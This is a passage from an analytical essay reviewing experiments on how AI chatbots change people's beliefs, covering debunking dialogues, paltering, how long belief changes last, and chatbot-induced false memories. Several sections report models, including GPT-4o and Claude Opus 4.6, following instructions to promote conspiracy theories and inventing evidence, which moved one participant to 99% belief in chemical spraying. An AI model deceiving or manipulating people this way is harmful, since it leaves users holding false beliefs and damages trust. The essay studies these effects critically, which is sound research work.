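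The study included 2,036 Americans. Those who agreed with at least one conspiracy theory on a list were asked to reflect on a theory they believed. A chatbot asked some of them for their reasons for believing it and then for their doubts. The others wrote down either their reasons or their doubts without a chatbot. Belief fell by a statistically significant amount in all three groups, and no group differed significantly from another, so the chatbot did not clearly reduce belief more than writing without one.

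Every participant did a reflection task, so there was no control group to show how much of the fall was ordinary drift. Some of it may have been. The lack of a control group also makes it hard to compare the effect with that of a debunking dialogue. Meyer and colleagues found no significant effect among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies, or among those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. They suspect that people in this last group were actually reporting how sure they were of their view.

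Even if questioning moves people less than evidence does, it is a clearer case of earned change. Suppose the chatbot asks Dana what makes her hesitate about the explosives. She replies that wiring an occupied office building would have taken many people many nights, and that none of them has come forward. Her rating drops from 80 to 70. She supplied that reason herself, she can repeat it to a friend, and she didn't have to believe anything the chatbot told her. Owen couldn't defer to the chatbot in the same conversation, because it gives no verdict.

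This need not conflict with *Just the facts*, where a model without facts had much less effect. That model tried to persuade people while withholding reasons, whereas the street epistemologist had people look for their own reasons.

An earned doubt can still be mistaken. Another group in the study wrote down their doubts about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in those claims fell about as much as belief in the conspiracy theories did. Asking people for doubts may lower their confidence in whatever they are asked about. Meyer and colleagues worry that someone could use the technique to weaken true beliefs. Choosing which beliefs to question would be a kind of bias even if every question were fair. Reflection also can't supply facts that Dana has never heard, such as that the planes knocked the insulation off the steel.

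### Weighing an argument or being impressed by it

Taking the facts out of a debunking dialogue makes it much less persuasive, so people respond to what looks like evidence. This doesn't show that they checked the evidence or even followed how it bore on the conclusion. A participant who works through the argument about steel will find it more convincing than a bare denial, but so will one who skims it and assumes that anyone who can quote so many temperatures must be right. The link between information density and persuasion in the policy experiments is consistent with both kinds of reading. In the concise version in *Just the facts*, halving the length of the replies did not make them detectably less persuasive. This is only slight evidence against the skimming explanation, because a short reply can still contain many figures.

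To tell these participants apart, researchers could vary the quality of the argument while keeping its appearance the same. Two groups of people who believe explosives brought down the towers might each read 200 words containing five true facts. One group would learn how much strength steel loses at a given temperature, how hot the fires got and what happened to the insulation. The other would learn facts irrelevant to whether fire could bring the towers down, such as that they had 110 storeys and that jet fuel is a kind of kerosene. Independent readers would check beforehand that both texts were equally clear and confident. If belief fell equally in both groups, participants were probably responding to the appearance of an argument. If it fell much further in the first group, they must have noticed which facts were relevant.

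Danry and colleagues came close to this test using short AI explanations of news headlines, and their participants partly discounted irrelevant reasons. People may do worse with a long reply. A debunking version would also need many participants, and detecting a difference of a quarter takes about four times as many as detecting a difference of a half.

Even a clear result would cover only one part of weighing an argument. Dana can judge whether a temperature is relevant without being able to judge whether it is correct. The researchers could add a second comparison by telling half of each group that the text came from a source with a poor record. People who weigh evidence well should then discount the figures they can't check but still accept what they can work out for themselves, such as that a beam can fail without melting.

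Another approach is to ask participants afterwards what reason changed their minds and then make them defend it. *Just the facts* did the first half by collecting explanations from people whose belief had fallen. But "it gave me a lot of facts" and "I hadn't realised that steel weakens before it melts" both credit the evidence, and only the second gives a reason that a friend could assess. An interviewer could reply that builders insulate steel against fire, and see whether the participant can answer, admits that she doesn't know, or says only that the AI told her so. Judges who didn't know how much her belief rating had changed would score the answers. Admitting ignorance shouldn't count heavily against her, since she may have understood the argument even if it didn't cover the objection.

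People are good at inventing reasons after the fact, so a fluent defence might not reveal what changed her mind. Researchers could then tell her that one of the model's figures was wrong. If her belief rests on that figure, her confidence should move back towards where it started. If they withdraw a fact that played no part in her reason, her confidence should hardly change, unless the error makes her trust the other claims less. Someone like Owen, who has only the model's word, would have no way to tell which correction mattered.

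## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

People in these conversations respond to what looks like evidence, and an invented fact can look as much like evidence as a real one. Real facts might still persuade better, because they fit together and hold up under questioning. Researchers use the term "truth advantage" for how much further the same persuader moves people towards true claims than towards false ones. The debunking experiments couldn't measure it because the model nearly always argued for true claims. Measuring it requires making the same model argue for falsehoods too, which Costello and colleagues call "bunking".

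In January, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported three bunking experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. A July revision adds a fourth, bringing the total to 3,996 Americans, and has a more hopeful title, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

### One model on both sides

The researchers asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. They did not compare how far belief falls among believers with how far it rises among sceptics, because the two groups differ psychologically in many ways and a gap might reflect the people rather than the arguments. Random assignment put the same sort of people in both groups, and an average starting belief of about 55 left nearly as much room to rise as to fall. An AI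 fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for them nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

No group chatted about pets this time, because belief had hardly changed in such groups before. Some participants may have adjusted their ratings to please the researchers, but they would have done so in both groups, so the comparison between bunking and debunking should be fairly sound even if both effects are somewhat exaggerated.

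In the first experiment, which used a model with almost no safeguards, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points, about as much as debunking lowered it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 points in favour of bunking. The second experiment used the standard, publicly available GPT-4o. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9, again with no significant difference. Despite its safeguards, the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to.

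One participant in the second experiment started out 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with the idea and invented evidence for it. The participant wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power" and ended up 99% confident.

Participants in the first experiment seem to have preferred the misleading model, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it persuades people. They gave the bunking model 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the debunking model, and found it more collaborative. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after bunking. This may be partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgement while the bunking model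 supported it. But an analysis pooling all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, found slightly higher ratings for debunking.

Bunking also raised belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. The matching fall after debunking therefore can't show that people recognised good arguments.

### Large shifts and corrections

The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more common with debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the bunking group. Bunking convinced many people that a theory might have something to it, while debunking led a smaller number to more or less abandon theirs. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. The scale may explain some of this, because someone who starts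 at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

To avoid leaving people with false beliefs, the researchers told everyone in the bunking group after the final rating that the model had misled them, and had another copy of it rebut its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. The person who had been 99% sure about the chemicals dropped to 10%.

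So people can be talked out of these new beliefs, at least within minutes of forming them. But those who had heard only the case against their theory ended 12 to 13 points below their starting level, so the false arguments may still have had some effect after the correction. The correcting conversations could also be shorter, which might account for some of the gap. In ordinary life, a misleading chatbot doesn't tell people afterward that it misled them. That disclosure alone gave participants a strong reason to reject what they had heard, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rebuttal. Because the correction came immediately, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

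### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. They call this a truth constraint. An AI model with web search then checked the claims from all three experiments and scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The table counts claims that scored below 40 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after bunking | Belief after debunking | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
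|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Adding one instruction to GPT-4o's prompt reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half, with no detectable effect on its ability to debunk them. This worked only because GPT-4o could distinguish its false claims from its true ones fairly well.

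The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, roughly 64% of the standard model's 11.9. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations where the model ended up arguing against the theory. Based on their figures, the split seems more even, because the drop from 11.9 to 7.6 points accounts for more than half of the total reduction in the model's effect.

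The researchers also compared bunking and debunking only on theories that the truthful model would argue either way. Debunking moved people 3.1 points further (confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). This comes closest to testing true conclusions against false ones under the same rules, and the true ones were slightly more persuasive. Most of the gap in the table's last row comes from weaker cases that the model declined to make.

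### Misleading people with true facts

Even the truthful model raised belief in conspiracy theories when it argued for them. The researchers sorted each experiment's conversations of this kind, called bunking conversations, by the average accuracy of their claims. In the most accurate quarter, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The first two increases are a little below the average for all bunking conversations, and the third is slightly above it. Bunking therefore doesn't depend on a large number of false claims. But we can't tell from these figures how much a false claim adds, because even the most accurate conversations contained some and nobody assigned accuracy at random.

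Costello and colleagues use "paltering" to mean misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) groups it with empty rhetoric and unsupported assertions as ways a language model can produce text without regard for the truth. A model can palter by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two true claims side by side so that they seem connected.

Suppose a model tries to convince Dana that explosives brought down the Twin Towers. It tells her that burning jet fuel can't melt steel, that fire alone had never destroyed a high-rise with a protected steel frame, and that a third building fell that day although no plane hit it. It adds that the agency that blamed the fires is part of the federal government, which once ran secret mind-control experiments. All of this is true, so if Dana looks up each claim, she may trust the model more than before. But she still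 won't know that the planes knocked the insulation off the steel, because the model left that out.

A fact-checker who rated these claims one by one would give the conversation a perfect score, so the near-perfect score of the 2024 debunking dialogues is only weak evidence that they presented their subjects fairly. Looking up the premises later, the best defence against taking arguments on trust, also fails against paltering, because the premises are true. Dana heard no lies, and if she has weighed the five facts and can repeat them to a friend, she has earned her belief in the explosives.

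A test of whether a model influences people fairly would therefore have to examine what it leaves out. Before the conversation, an expert could list the facts that would matter most to a sensible, undecided person, and judges could then count how many the model mentioned. Alternatively, researchers could have a second model argue the other side to participants and measure how much of the change in belief remains. Both are harder than checking claims, partly because people disagree about what counts as misleading. When two of the researchers working with Jones and colleagues marked which conversations in the same set contained misleading statements, their agreement was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was at least 0.48 for everything else they marked, including plain falsehoods.

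Persuaders who are free to lie seem to rarely rely on paltering alone. Of the 3,563 conversations Jones and colleagues collected, only 1.4% contained misleading statements without any false ones. A rule against false claims may therefore increase paltering, because persuaders who can no longer lie will look for another way to win.

### Four newer models

The fourth experiment replaced GPT-4o with four of the most advanced models available at the time. The models kept their usual safety settings, but the researchers told them they could invent evidence.

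| Model told to argue for the theory | Did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the models (Claude, Grok and Gemini) promoted conspiracy theories more effectively than GPT-4o had. When told to debunk the theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Gemini was therefore better at debunking, although Claude was, if anything, better at promoting the theories. Of the three, the one that made the fewest false claims also moved people furthest towards the theory. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the evidence from the policy experiments that lies aren't especially persuasive.

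GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. People who talked to it came away believing their theory less. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o almost always complied, so models from the same company can differ a great deal in how much they resist such instructions. Costello and colleagues conclude that developers have to build in this resistance deliberately, since the other three models didn't have it.

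### What people were willing to post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The researchers kept the posts offline to avoid spreading conspiracy theories. Five AI models rated which side each post took.

After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, the share who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect as bunking on what people would post. Yet the two had changed private belief by about the same amount.

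Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. That would limit how far falsehoods spread beyond the people who first believe them. It is less clear that this caution shows respect for evidence, because the gap was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the direction the model argued for. Debunking may have reminded some of them that others look down on conspiracy theories. If so, the effect would protect whatever view is respectable, and where that view is wrong, it would make people slower to post the truth.

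### People who are already sure

Jones and colleagues also measured the truth advantage in their experiments on AI advisers' track records. Students felt unsure about the final question of the first experiment. On that question, the model persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This agrees with the bunking experiments, in which participants were also unsure.

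The advantage of true claims over false ones grows with people's confidence in their original answer. The researchers combined 677 conversations from four experiments in which a model disagreed with the participant and the model's record gave no clue whether it was right. They estimate a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this increase came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's chance of talking them into a falsehood fell from 82% to 60%. People who were confidently wrong remained almost as easy to correct as people who were unsure.

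Whether the AI argues its case also seems to matter. In one experiment, some participants got only a bare verdict from the AI, which was about as likely to sway them when it was false (32%) as when it was true (25%). When the model argued its case and nobody revealed the answers, it persuaded people of truths 81% of the time and of falsehoods 48% of the time. The comparison was unplanned, and the gap was not detectable in people's first conversations. Still, it supports the hopeful view in a way the bunking experiments don't, because in this setting hearing an argument, rather than just a verdict, helped people separate true from false.

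One reason is that some falsehoods are hard to defend. A sourdough starter that doubles every day will be half its day-ten size on day nine. When the researchers told a model to argue that it would reach that size on day five, the model abandoned the claim and gave the right answer in 54% of conversations. Across all the experiments, models abandoned their assigned position 8% of the time when defending falsehoods and only once in 1,467 conversations when defending truths. GPT-5, the newest model tested, never did so, but the researchers had removed the sourdough question and others like it before testing that model.

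The bunking experiments may therefore understate the advantage of true claims in the population as a whole. Most people are quite sure that the Earth is round, and a model would probably have less effect on them than on someone who is 50% sure. But confidence protects people only if they are right. On questions that the researchers had picked for being tricky, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for true claims on such topics.

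### How often a model would have to be right

The bunking figures suggest a rough calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from any experiment. Suppose a model argues for the true side of a question with probability *a* and for the false side otherwise. Suppose also that it moves people towards the truth by *D* points when it is right, as in debunking, and away from it by *B* points when it is wrong, as in bunking. Then:

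average movement towards the truth = *a* × *D* − (1 − *a*) × *B*

The model's good and harm cancel out on average when *a* = *B* ÷ (*B* + *D*). For the standard GPT-4o, this break-even accuracy is 11.9 ÷ (11.9 + 12.9), or about 48%. For the version told to be truthful, it is about 29%. Claude Opus 4.6 would have to be right about 58% of the time, because it moved people further when bunking than when debunking.

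A model that was right half the time would move people towards the truth by about half a point on average without the truth constraint and by about 3 points with it. If the model was right 90% of the time, the averages would be 10.4 points without the constraint and 9.4 with it. A model that is usually right moves people towards the truth on average even if they can't tell when it is wrong, and the constraint adds little because the model makes few false claims for it to weaken.

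The standard model's 48% is probably a better guide than the 29% figure to cases where a model has learned something false. In the experiment, the model had instructions to argue for theories that it could often recognise as false, and the demand for accuracy gave it a reason to hold back. A model that doesn't recognise its error has no such reason, and would argue for it as confidently as for anything else.

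The formula also assumes everyone is unsure, although people who are confident and right are harder to mislead. It gives a mistaken belief about the moon landings the same weight as one about a drug dose. It leaves out whether people pass on their new beliefs and whether true and false beliefs fade at the same rate. It also gives the same result whether a model makes different mistakes with different people or the same mistake with everyone. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) argues that randomly scattered errors are less likely to create a society-wide misconception. Two models with the same value of *a* could therefore do very different amounts of harm.

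### An advantage by nature or by design

On a pessimistic reading of these experiments, being true doesn't in itself make a claim more persuasive. Costello and colleagues call the process by which models persuade "truth-blind from the receiver's side", because people can't check facts during a conversation. Their results support this well for people who are unsure, but it is too strong as a general claim, given what Jones and colleagues found among people who were confident and right. Trusting AI more doesn't help people tell true claims from false ones either. Across the four bunking experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further towards falsehoods as well as away from them.

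On a more optimistic reading, developers can supply the advantage that listeners lack. An instruction to be truthful cut bunking by more than half, and GPT-5.2 resisted bunking without being told to. This is compatible with the pessimistic reading, which is about listeners rather than models, but the two readings differ on what to expect outside the laboratory. Such an instruction doesn't protect anyone from a campaign that writes its own instructions, and the campaign can choose Grok over GPT-5.2. Resistance that a developer trains into a model is harder to remove, but it has to be present in every capable model a campaign could use, and in early 2026 one of the four models tested had it.

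An advantage designed for true claims also helps any claim the model treats as true. Jones and colleagues point out that the models in their experiments would have given the true answers if asked neutrally, so the models may argue better for whatever answer they would give anyway. This makes no practical difference for the moon landings, where the models' usual answer is true. But if a model had learned a falsehood, or its developer had trained it to favour one, an instruction to argue only from accurate claims could lead it to persuade people to give up true beliefs.

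## What lasting belief change does and does not show

Participants in the bunking experiments gave their final ratings within minutes of the conversation. Ratings given that soon may reflect politeness, or an argument that will seem weaker the next day. It would mean more if people gave the same answer two months later, when nobody was waiting for them to concede. This is why Costello and colleagues put weight on the later surveys in their first study of conspiracy beliefs. They reason that change from understanding should outlast change from pressure or politeness, so people whose beliefs stayed changed had probably understood something.

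### Where the inference comes from

The theory behind this reasoning is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about what a message says, for example by comparing it with what you already know or looking for holes in it. People elaborate more when they care about the subject and have enough time and knowledge. The central and peripheral routes to persuasion are the high and low ends of the elaboration scale. The model predicts that attitudes formed with a lot of elaboration will last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more.

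One reason to expect this is that thinking through an argument gives its conclusion more connections in memory. If Dana works through the argument about steel, she links her new view to the candle that sagged without melting, and the next soft candle may remind her of that view. If Owen lowers his rating because the chatbot seemed clever, he has only his impression of the chatbot to remind him.

Shelly Chaiken tested something close to this in an experiment published in 1980. Students read a message containing two arguments or six, from a speaker they had reason to like or dislike. Those who expected to discuss the topic later responded mainly to the number of arguments, while the others responded mainly to how likeable the speaker was. More than a week later, the first group's opinions had lasted better. In 1992, Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty compared people who enjoy thinking with people who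 don't. Advertisements for an answering machine improved both groups' opinions of it about equally, but two days later the people who enjoy thinking had kept more of the change. The two groups resemble Dana and Owen, whose answers are the same at first and differ only later.

These results support the theory, but over days, not months. They also test whether careful thought leads to lasting change, whereas the argument about chatbots infers careful thought from lasting change. Changes made without careful thought may last too, and how much we can learn from a lasting change depends on how often they do. Suppose that 80% of the changes people make by weighing arguments survive for two months, compared with 40% of those they make by deferring. If both kinds were equally common at first, two-thirds of the surviving changes would come from weighing arguments. If 70% of the deferential changes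 survived, the share would be only 53%, and we would have learned almost nothing from the follow-up. These percentages are invented, and the argument about chatbots depends on the real ones.

The theory also concerns how hard people think, not what they think about. Petty and Cacioppo allow that careful thinkers may treat a speaker's expertise as evidence. A patient who has looked carefully into his doctor's record could therefore trust her for years without knowing why his lump is harmless.

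### How much remained

| What the conversation changed | Later survey | People in the original experiment | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues, first study) | 10 days and two months | 748 after the correction | Still present at two months |
| Policy attitudes, first conversation (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, first experiment) | One month | 29,560 across 13 models | 36% for GPT-4o |
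| Policy attitudes, second conversation (same experiment) | One month | As above | 42% for GPT-4o |
| Preference between Trump and Harris (Lin and colleagues) | About a month | More than 2,300 | Roughly a third |

The claim that conspiracy beliefs remain weaker for two months rests on the smaller of the two original studies, the only one with later surveys. The notes to the corrected data state that the effect remained, but not how much of it. The correction also kept the original article's restrictions on whose later answers counted. Nyhan's two replications make the immediate effect more credible, but Retraction Watch does not report whether he and his students surveyed participants again.

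For policy attitudes, the published figures imply that a conversation with GPT-4o first moved people by about 10 points, of which about 4 were left after a month. The share that lasted was similar in both conversations, although the first covered ten issues that the researchers had picked from opinion polls and the second drew on a much larger set. In the American election experiment, a third of Trump voters' 3.9-point move towards Harris would be 1.3 points. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, see the surviving third as an answer to critics who thought the shifts were volatile and inconsequential. It does answer the claim that nothing lasts, but the critics were right about most of the shift, which had gone within a month.

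The policy and election figures don't extend beyond about a month, and a single later survey can't show how the shift faded. If people lose 60% of the remaining shift each month, 10 points shrink to 4 after one month, 1.6 after two and 0.6 after three. If they lost most of it in the first few days and then settled, the 4 points might still be there a year later. The longest follow-up of an AI conversation described so far is the charity experiment, in which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. But donations are a different outcome, and the effect on people's opinion of the charity may have lasted longer.

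The follow-up also didn't cover the strongest persuaders, because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues added the reward model and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o only in later experiments. So we can't tell from the one-month figures how well the 15.9-point shifts produced by the most persuasive combinations lasted.

An average lasting shift of 4 points, or 40% of the original change, can arise in at least two ways. Four people in ten might keep their whole shift while the other six return to where they began, or all ten might keep four-tenths of it. Only the first pattern looks like a mixture of Danas and Owens, so the average alone doesn't justify treating the surviving 40% as earned and the missing 60% as politeness. Researchers could start to tell the patterns apart by plotting each participant's later rating against the earlier ones, although ratings fluctuate enough from one survey to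 the next to make the patterns harder to distinguish.

### Other reasons a rating might stay down

Someone who told a survey in June that she had stopped believing a conspiracy theory may say so again in August because she remembers changing her mind and wants to seem consistent to the same researchers, even if she has forgotten the exact rating she gave. To test this, researchers could skip the rating right after the conversation for a random half of the participants. If that half's beliefs had changed just as much two months later, repeating an earlier answer could not be the cause.

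Participants had no earlier answer to repeat when they were asked about the second attempt on Trump's life, yet those who had been through the debunking dialogue were less suspicious. The Kirk follow-up was less conclusive. According to New Atlas, the researchers suggest that a single conversation could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. The lower suspicion is better evidence that participants learned something than a repeated rating would be, but it doesn't identify what they learned. Some may have learned that early reports of a shooting are usually confused, and others that researchers disapprove of people who suspect plots.

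Drop-out can make a belief change look lasting when it is fading. Suppose 100 people talk to a model. Half of them lower their belief ratings by 30 points and the other half don't change theirs, so the average drop is 15 points. Over the next two months, the drop among those who changed shrinks by a quarter, to 22.5 points. All 50 of them return for the second survey because they enjoyed the conversation, but half of those who didn't change stay away because they are tired of being lectured. The average drop among the 75 who return is 15 points, the same as on the day of the conversation. The true average for all 100 is about 11.

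Such losses are large enough to matter. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested "prebunking", which warns people about false claims before they meet them, through articles and chatbot conversations about election rumours. Of the 5,432 registered voters in their first survey, 4,385 took the second one to three weeks later, so about a fifth were missing. Researchers can check for the problem by recalculating the immediate effect using only the people who came back. In the imaginary case it would be 20 points, and the fall to 15 would show that the effect had faded. They can also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that everyone who left stayed at their original view. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this for the people who quit partway through a survey, between 1.7% and 3.5% in each conversation, and their main results held. The same assumption is a much harder test for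 a study missing a fifth of its participants.

The study by Linegar and colleagues also illustrates how events can alter a persistence figure. Americans voted between its two surveys, and Trump's victory probably made some of his supporters less inclined to suspect fraud, whether or not they had read any warnings. If the control group becomes less suspicious, its gap with the treated group narrows, and the effect appears to fade even though nobody in the treated group has gone back to an old belief. A gap can also stay wide because the control group becomes more suspicious.

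### Imposed beliefs that last

The durability of a belief is not a good sign that someone weighed the reasons for it. Beliefs from childhood often last for decades with little examination. For example, many people grow up hearing from their parents that they will get cramp if they swim after lunch. They accept this without evidence, and 50 years later they tell their grandchildren to wait an hour.

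Merely seeing a statement twice also leaves adults somewhat more inclined to believe it a month later. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Emma Henderson and colleagues (2021) showed people trivia statements, then had them rate the truth of those statements and some new ones immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. At every interval, people rated the repeated statements as truer. The difference shrank over time but was still present after a month. We can say little more than that about the effect of AI conversations on policy attitudes. People in the study saw the repeated statements only twice, whereas a campaign would repeat its claims more often.

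An older experiment suggests that as a source's influence fades, people can come to accept claims they had discounted. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles that they attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. They told some students that an article about atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because students had come to agree more with the articles from sources they distrusted. They seem to have remembered the message but stopped connecting it with its source. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and later studies found it only under some conditions. If it applies to chatbots, a warning that a model is biased could lose its force within weeks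 while readers still remember the model's claims. The content would outlast the influence of its source, as the hopeful view expects, even though readers had good reason to discount it.

A chatbot can also change what people think they remember. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию*, a report in Russian, describes an experiment in which 180 people read an article about drug development, an election in Thailand or shoplifting in Britain. After a short distraction, some read an AI summary of the article, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. Some versions of the summary and the chatbot were accurate, while others mixed false details with true ones. Participants then saw 15 points, 5 of which were not in the article, and said which ones had been in it.

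People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. They were also less sure of their correct answers than people who had received accurate information. The misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than the control condition, a difference that could be due to chance. So the conversation itself seems to have led people to remember false details, although with 36 people in each group, it is uncertain whether it did so more than the summary.

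These participants answered within the same session. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) retested people after a week. Two hundred people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions about it, some of them misleading. Those who answered in conversation with a language-model chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group. They had about as many when they were retested.

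A false memory is an unusual kind of imposed belief because the person who has it thinks she has good reason for it. If Dana wrongly remembers reading in the government's report that steel keeps 90% of its strength in a fire, she will cite the report to her friend in good faith. She will sound like someone who really had read it there, both to the friend and to a researcher who asks for her reasons.

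Some lasting changes don't fit either label well. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in 2016 that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and mostly avoided arguing from statistics. Nobody imposed anything on these voters, but a list of facts didn't persuade them either. In the British policy experiments, models that imitated this technique did worse than models just told to be persuasive. That ranking is based on ratings given right after the conversation, and could be different after three months.

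### Earned beliefs that fade

Suppose Dana's rating for the explosives theory is still 30 after two months. When a researcher asks her why, she says she looked into it once and it didn't hold up. She remembers something about steel, but not the temperature or why it mattered that the steel didn't need to melt. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that this is normal, because people don't keep track of their reasons for most of what they believe, and doing so would leave no room for anything else.

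Her belief has lasted, but she can't give the reasons for it now, so it no longer meets the definition of an earned belief. A chart of average ratings would still count her as a success for understanding. She now defers to her earlier self, which is more sensible than deferring to a stranger, since she knows roughly how careful she tends to be. But if the friend brings up the insulation, she will have as little to say as Owen.

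Someone else may forget the same reasons and drift back to 60. She had remembered the rebuttal for only two weeks, after the theory had felt right to her for ten years. The hunger that Sutton described may also be part of why she drifts back. The follow-up survey would count this as a change that faded, even though she weighed the evidence as well as anyone could ask on the day of the conversation.

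People can also have good reasons for moving back. A participant in the policy experiments heard only the model's case for a rent cap. Over the next month, he might talk to a landlord who has stopped letting out her flat, or read about a city where building slowed down. If he then returns most of the way to his first opinion, he is treating the model's case as one side of an argument. Voters in the last weeks of a presidential campaign hear the other side all day. So if two-thirds of an effect fades, that may be because people have weighed more evidence since, and it would be more concerning if they never changed their minds again.

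A rating taken two months later therefore needs a check alongside it on whether people can still explain why they changed their minds. Researchers could hold the interview proposed earlier, about people's reasons, both straight after the conversation and at the follow-up. If the people who could still explain the change had kept most of it and the others had lost theirs, that would support the link between durability and understanding. If ratings stayed down equally in both groups, something other than understanding must be keeping them down.

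### Falsehoods that nobody followed up

The most helpful comparison would be between true and false beliefs that the same model argued for equally well. If only the true ones lasted, that would suggest people later correct some of the errors they miss during the conversation. Costello and colleagues could not test this in the bunking experiments because they corrected participants right after the final rating. They had good reason to, since leaving people convinced for two months that the government is poisoning them would be a serious harm, and some of them might have acted on the belief or told their families.

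This leaves a gap in the earlier estimate that the standard GPT-4o has to be right 48% of the time to do more good than harm. The estimate assumes that true and false beliefs fade at the same rate. If the share of false belief change that survived were half the share of true change that did, the figure would drop to about 32%. In the reverse case, it would rise to about 65%.

Either is plausible. Someone who leaves a conversation believing in chemical spraying will probably mention it to somebody who disagrees, and most of what she reads in newspapers or encyclopedias will contradict her. But people who are drawn to a theory may look for others who share it, and the bunking model's claims had the advantage of novelty. If the claim is an obscure one about a medicine or a local politician, there may be nobody to contradict it.

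Existing data could provide some evidence. In the first policy experiment, GPT-4o made both accurate and inaccurate claims, and participants rated their attitudes again a month later. Researchers could compare how much of the attitude change lasted after the more accurate conversations and after the less accurate ones. Because the errors were not randomly assigned, a difference might reflect the issues on which GPT-4o made most of them rather than the errors themselves.

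A cleaner experiment would use harmless falsehoods. Chan and colleagues left their participants' false memories uncorrected for a week so that they could count them again, so a delay is possible when the stakes are low enough. One model could persuade half of a group of undecided people that flight recorders are black and the other half that they are orange, using equally good arguments, then ask them again a month later and tell them the truth. The result might not carry over to beliefs about who destroyed the Twin Towers. People seldom discuss the colour of flight recorders, so a false belief about it would rarely be challenged, and few people would want to keep it.

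## Whether results about facts carry over to moral views

The best-known experiments concern factual claims, such as claims about the Twin Towers, and it isn't obvious that their results tell us much about moral views. People can also ask a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat pork or sell a kidney, and no reference book will settle those questions as it would the colour of a flight recorder. The worry about unearned belief is strongest for such questions, because many philosophers who are happy for people to take facts on trust think people should work out their moral views for themselves.

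### Taking a moral view on trust

Most people would believe a stranger at a station who told them that the next train leaves at 9.14. The philosopher Alison Hills describes a moral case in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Even if the friend is right, Eleanor's belief seems to lack something.

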